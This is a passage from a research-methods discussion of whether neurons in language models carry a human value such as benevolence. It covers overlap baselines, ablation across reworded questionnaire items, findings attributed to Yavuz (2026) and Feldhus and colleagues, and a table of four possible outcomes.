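Chance is also too low a standard for the overlap. If the method selected neurons from only two layers, two random sets from those layers would share 1.4 neurons on average instead of 0.09. A more informative baseline would be the overlap between two sets selected with wording A, using different benevolence portraits for each. If those two sets shared 70 neurons, an overlap ratio of 0.21, changing the wording would make little more difference than changing the portraits.

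The researcher should also select neurons for another value, such as power. If the sets for power and benevolence under wording A shared 90 neurons, while the sets for benevolence under the two wordings shared 60, the wording would influence the selection more than the value.

Finally, the researcher should ablate the neurons found with wording B. If the score fell by 0.8 on wording B and 0.2 on wording A, the location would seem to depend on the wording. If it fell by 0.8 on both, these neurons would control the score on both wordings, and the search with wording A would have found a less general set.

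### Transfer without specific content

Even if the neurons' effects carried over completely to reworded questions, this would not prove that the neurons carry a value. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a model with 0.6 billion parameters ten factual questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The effects carried over to reworded questions, and zeroing the same neurons reduced the preference by 24% on ten new questions.

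But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from other questions about capitals, the preference hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so the neurons showed no sign of carrying information about a particular city. Setting the activations to zero removed something that the model used for all of these questions. Neurons that help a model use the PVQ's answer scale could pass the joint test in the same way. Replacing their activations with those from a power portrait in the same wording would reveal this.

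Yavuz also found neurons tied to the content of a question. When asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, the models answered "Scar". Yavuz then copied in the activations of 12 neurons from a question about who the main character is, and the answer changed to "Simba". On similar two-step questions, copying activations this way reversed which answer the models preferred in most cases. The combinations of neurons with the largest effects were nearly the same across rewordings of a question, and these neurons had much smaller effects on unrelated questions.

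These results show that some sets of neurons can affect answers across different wordings of a question without affecting every question equally. The results come from at most 11 such questions in each of three models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence of how common such neurons are.

### Four combinations of answers and neurons

A joint test can have four broad outcomes. In the table, neurons count as shared if the sets found with two different wordings overlap about as much as the sets found in two searches with the same wording, and if ablating either wording's set affects the answers to both wordings.

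| | Shared neurons | Differing neurons |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable answers** | The value may have a common location, or the neurons may be needed for any answer | The model reaches the same answer in different ways |
| **Unstable answers** | The neurons respond differently to the two wordings, or other parts of the model change the answer | The model may treat the wordings as different questions |

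If a value has a fixed location in the model, answers should stay stable when the question is reworded, and the different wordings should share neurons. The capital-city experiment shows that the researcher must still check that these neurons carry information about benevolence in particular.

If the answers are stable but the neurons differ, the value profile may still be a dependable measurement, but "the benevolence neurons" would not be a meaningful phrase. The invented test would be an example of this if the model gave the same answers to both wordings, because most of the effect did not transfer. One explanation is that the location depends on the wording, as Chen and colleagues propose for facts. Another is that the model has several sets of neurons that can produce the answer. In Yavuz's two-step questions, either of two sets with no neurons in common could often change the answer.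 This happened for 3 of the 10 questions whose answers changed in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third. Ablating such sets together as well as separately would show whether they compensate for each other.

If rewording a question changed a model's answers even though the same neurons were involved, a fixed location would not guarantee a stable profile. Feldhus and colleagues found something similar when they changed the answer format instead of the wording. The models they studied used a common set of components to judge a text and other components to turn the judgment into a number or a word. Gemma 3 12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. To test whether the shared neurons cause a change in a value rating, a researcher could copy their activations from the original wording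 into the reworded one. If the original rating returned, the difference between the wordings would lie in those neurons. If it did not, the difference would probably arise elsewhere in the model.

If both the answers and the neurons differ between the two wordings, the rewording may have changed the question's meaning, so the researcher should first check whether people also answer the two versions differently. If people answer them alike, the model's benevolence score and the neurons that produce it both depend on the wording. A study that used only one wording would miss both problems.
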